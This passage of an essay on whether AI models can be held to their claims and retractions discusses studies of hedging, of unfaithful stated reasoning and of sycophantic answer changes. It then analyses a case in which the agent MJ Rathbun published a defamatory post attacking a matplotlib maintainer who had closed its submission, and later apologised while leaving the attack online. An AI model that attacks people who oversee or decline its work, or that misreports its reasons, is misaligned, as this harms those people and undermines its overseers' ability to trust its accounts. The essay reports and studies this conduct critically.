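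This criticism may be unfair, because the studies were invented. If the model treated their findings as a supposition, it was right to answer conditionally. Muhammad replies that he objects to the hedging because it let the model describe how its claim would be defeated without accepting anything that would defeat it, not because it was cautious. He could have settled the matter by showing the model a real study that conflicted with one of its claims.

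He also considers the objection that people would respond in the same way, since many would adopt the new vocabulary, keep their old opinion, and respond to the findings with many qualifications. He answers that others can later remind a person of what she said and hold her to her revision, whereas nothing binds Claude, and its readers supply the continuity. That may be true, but the three answers are not evidence for it, because a cautious politician could have written all of them and one short conversation cannot show what either speaker would do the following week.

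Models may hedge out of habit. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 75 argumentative essays by models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 150 that people had published by 2022. He separated phrases that tie a claim to some evidence, such as "some studies suggest", from phrases that only sound hesitant, such as vague remarks about how complex a subject is. The models used the second kind at about twice the human writers' rate. In Brandom's terms, such phrases make it harder to say what the writer is committed to, and so what she would have to take back. But Bakhshi's prompts told the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty", an instruction the human writers were not given, and this may explain some of the difference.

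### Stated reasons and real ones

Suppose the owner asks the agent why it called the backup complete, and it says that it relied on the completion message. That explanation may be false even if the message exists. To test whether models give their real reasons, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. In their 2025 results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Jack Lindsey tested introspection more directly in another Anthropic experiment that year. He inserted a concept into a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time.

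A model's written reasoning can also shift towards the user's view along with its answer. According to *Talked Out of the Truth*, Mistral-Small-4's reasoning was sycophantic in 61.4% of cases after a single message and 56.73% under repeated pressure. So if the agent changes its answer and gives an argument for the change, the owner can't assume that the argument persuaded it, because it may have changed its answer in response to her insistence and produced the argument afterwards.

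People's explanations of their own behaviour are not very reliable either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nearly all denied that position had influenced them.

Such mistakes matter less for commitment than for blame. If the colleague says that she deleted the records because she thought they were copies, she commits herself to the view that this was a good reason, and the owner can hold her to it next time, even if she actually had a different reason. But the excuse clears her only if she did think they were copies. A model that misreports its own reasons might therefore still be able to take part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons, but its excuses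 and confessions would be poor evidence of what, if anything, it should be blamed for.

### Whether a withdrawal lasts

In an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, a model's consistency depended heavily on whether its earlier answer was visible. When given no advice, Gemma 3 12B never changed its answer if the earlier one was shown. When the earlier answer was hidden, the model sometimes chose differently the second time, and was more likely to do so the less confident it had been at first.

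In a further experiment, the model was asked which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right. Kumaran and colleagues then replaced its answer with the wrong one and asked for its final choice. On average it corrected the answer 74.5% of the time, so in about a quarter of cases it kept a wrong answer that it had never given. People can do something similar. In a Swedish experiment from 2005, volunteers chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the photograph of the other one. Most volunteers didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. But the volunteers could object that this was not their choice, and some did, whereas a model that reads a forged transcript can detect the error only from its knowledge of numbers.

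A test of whether withdrawing a claim constrains an agent's later conduct would require observing an agent that acts for days and can read its own records. A dispute on a software project in February 2026 comes close to such a test, although nobody designed it as one.

### An accusation, a defence and an apology

The dispute began when an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for setting up agents on one's own computer. Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, closed the submission because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers.

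The agent then published a post about Shambaugh, who quotes it at length in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. In the post, the agent accused him of prejudice, attributed his decision to "insecurity, plain and simple", and claimed that he was protecting "his little fiefdom". The agent also replied to the closed request with a link to the post, as Willison (2026) noted the next day.

The agent defended itself in a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun 2026), where it claims that its own change gained 36% in speed and complains that the project had accepted a change of Shambaugh's that gained only 25%. The post also lists what the agent planned to do next, including documenting further incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". But in a third post, dated the same day and preserved on Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, the agent admits that it "crossed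 a line" and that its response was "personal and unfair".

If a fair-minded observer treated the agent as a speaker, the score would look roughly like this:

| The agent's move | What it becomes committed to | What the observer does |
|---|---|---|
| Says that Shambaugh acted out of insecurity and prejudice | A claim about his motives, which it must justify if challenged | Denies entitlement, since he had given another reason and the agent offers no evidence against it |
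| Says that its change was faster than his | A claim about speed, and a charge of hypocrisy | Accepts the speed by default, but rejects the charge, since speed was not why he closed the request |
| Announces its next steps | Continuing to contribute, and recording further incidents | Waits to see whether it does |
| Says that maintainers have good reasons for their limits | A claim that conflicts with the charge of prejudice | Treats the charge as indefensible, and expects the agent to withdraw it |
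| Promises to read policies first and to discuss the work, not the people | Two practical commitments | Watches how it behaves |

The apology is better than many that people write. In it, the agent explains the maintainers' policy correctly, says what it should have done (ask for clarification), and makes promises that others can check. But it takes back the tone of its attack more clearly than the content. It never says that its charges of insecurity and hypocrisy against Shambaugh were false, and the attack stayed online after the apology appeared, so anyone who found it could repeat them. Shambaugh worried that an employer might ask a chatbot to review his job application, and that the chatbot would find the post and treat it as true. If a human colleague apologised for a slander but left it on the noticeboard, we would tell her to take it down, and if she refused, we would doubt that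 she meant the apology.

After making its promises, the agent went on submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh reports no further attacks, but he does not mention whether it read the projects' policies first. The absence of further attacks is hard to interpret because the agent's operator had intervened. In the fourth post of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh publishes an anonymous statement in which the operator says that he or she had responded to the bad reception by telling the agent "you should act more professional". So the agent may have kept its promise, or it may have followed an instruction. We could ask a human employee which it was and give her answer some weight. But in a later comment about its operator's guidance, reproduced in the third post in the series, the agent seemed to describe itself both as deployed by someone called MJ and as MJ.

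The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality, which included a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to stand down when it was right. This may explain the attack better than anything the agent said about fairness. The agent's stated reasons could still have been sincere, just as a person's upbringing may explain why she is quick to take offence at an injustice that she does care about. According to the same file, the agent would start each session fresh and its files were its memory. A promise could not have guided it the next day unless it had recorded the promise in those files or somewhere else it would read.

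The attack and the apology may have been written by different models, since the operator claimed to have switched between models from several companies. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction at 75%, that the operator ordered or approved it at 20%, and that a person was only pretending to be an AI at 5%. He supports the first possibility by noting that the agent was active for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in. These are reasonable guesses, but the operator is anonymous and nobody has seen the full logs. If a person wrote the apology, it isn't evidence of what a model does when it takes something back.

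### Why good behaviour would not settle the question

Suppose a later agent does much better. For a year it revises its claims in response to evidence but not pressure, withdraws anything that depended on a defeated claim, reports its reasons accurately, and keeps its promises across sessions. Its record would fit the rule "withdraw what you cannot defend". The gerrymandering argument implies that the record would also fit endlessly many other rules, such as "respond in the way raters of such exchanges have tended to prefer".

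Experimenters can rule out some of these alternatives by testing cases where they predict different behavior. For example, if raters like an apology even when the user is mistaken, experimenters can challenge the agent when it is right, much as Ma and colleagues challenged their models. But some alternatives would always remain, and no one could tell from the record or by examining the network which rule, if any, binds the agent.

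The colleague's record is much shorter and probably worse, but people hold her to the checking rule from her first week. She objects, gives excuses and holds them to it in return. So a model's failures and successes can't determine whether it is bound, but they do affect whether challenging it is worthwhile. If the firm's agent would retract a true report as readily as a false one, the owner learns nothing about the backup from its retraction and would need to check the disk herself.
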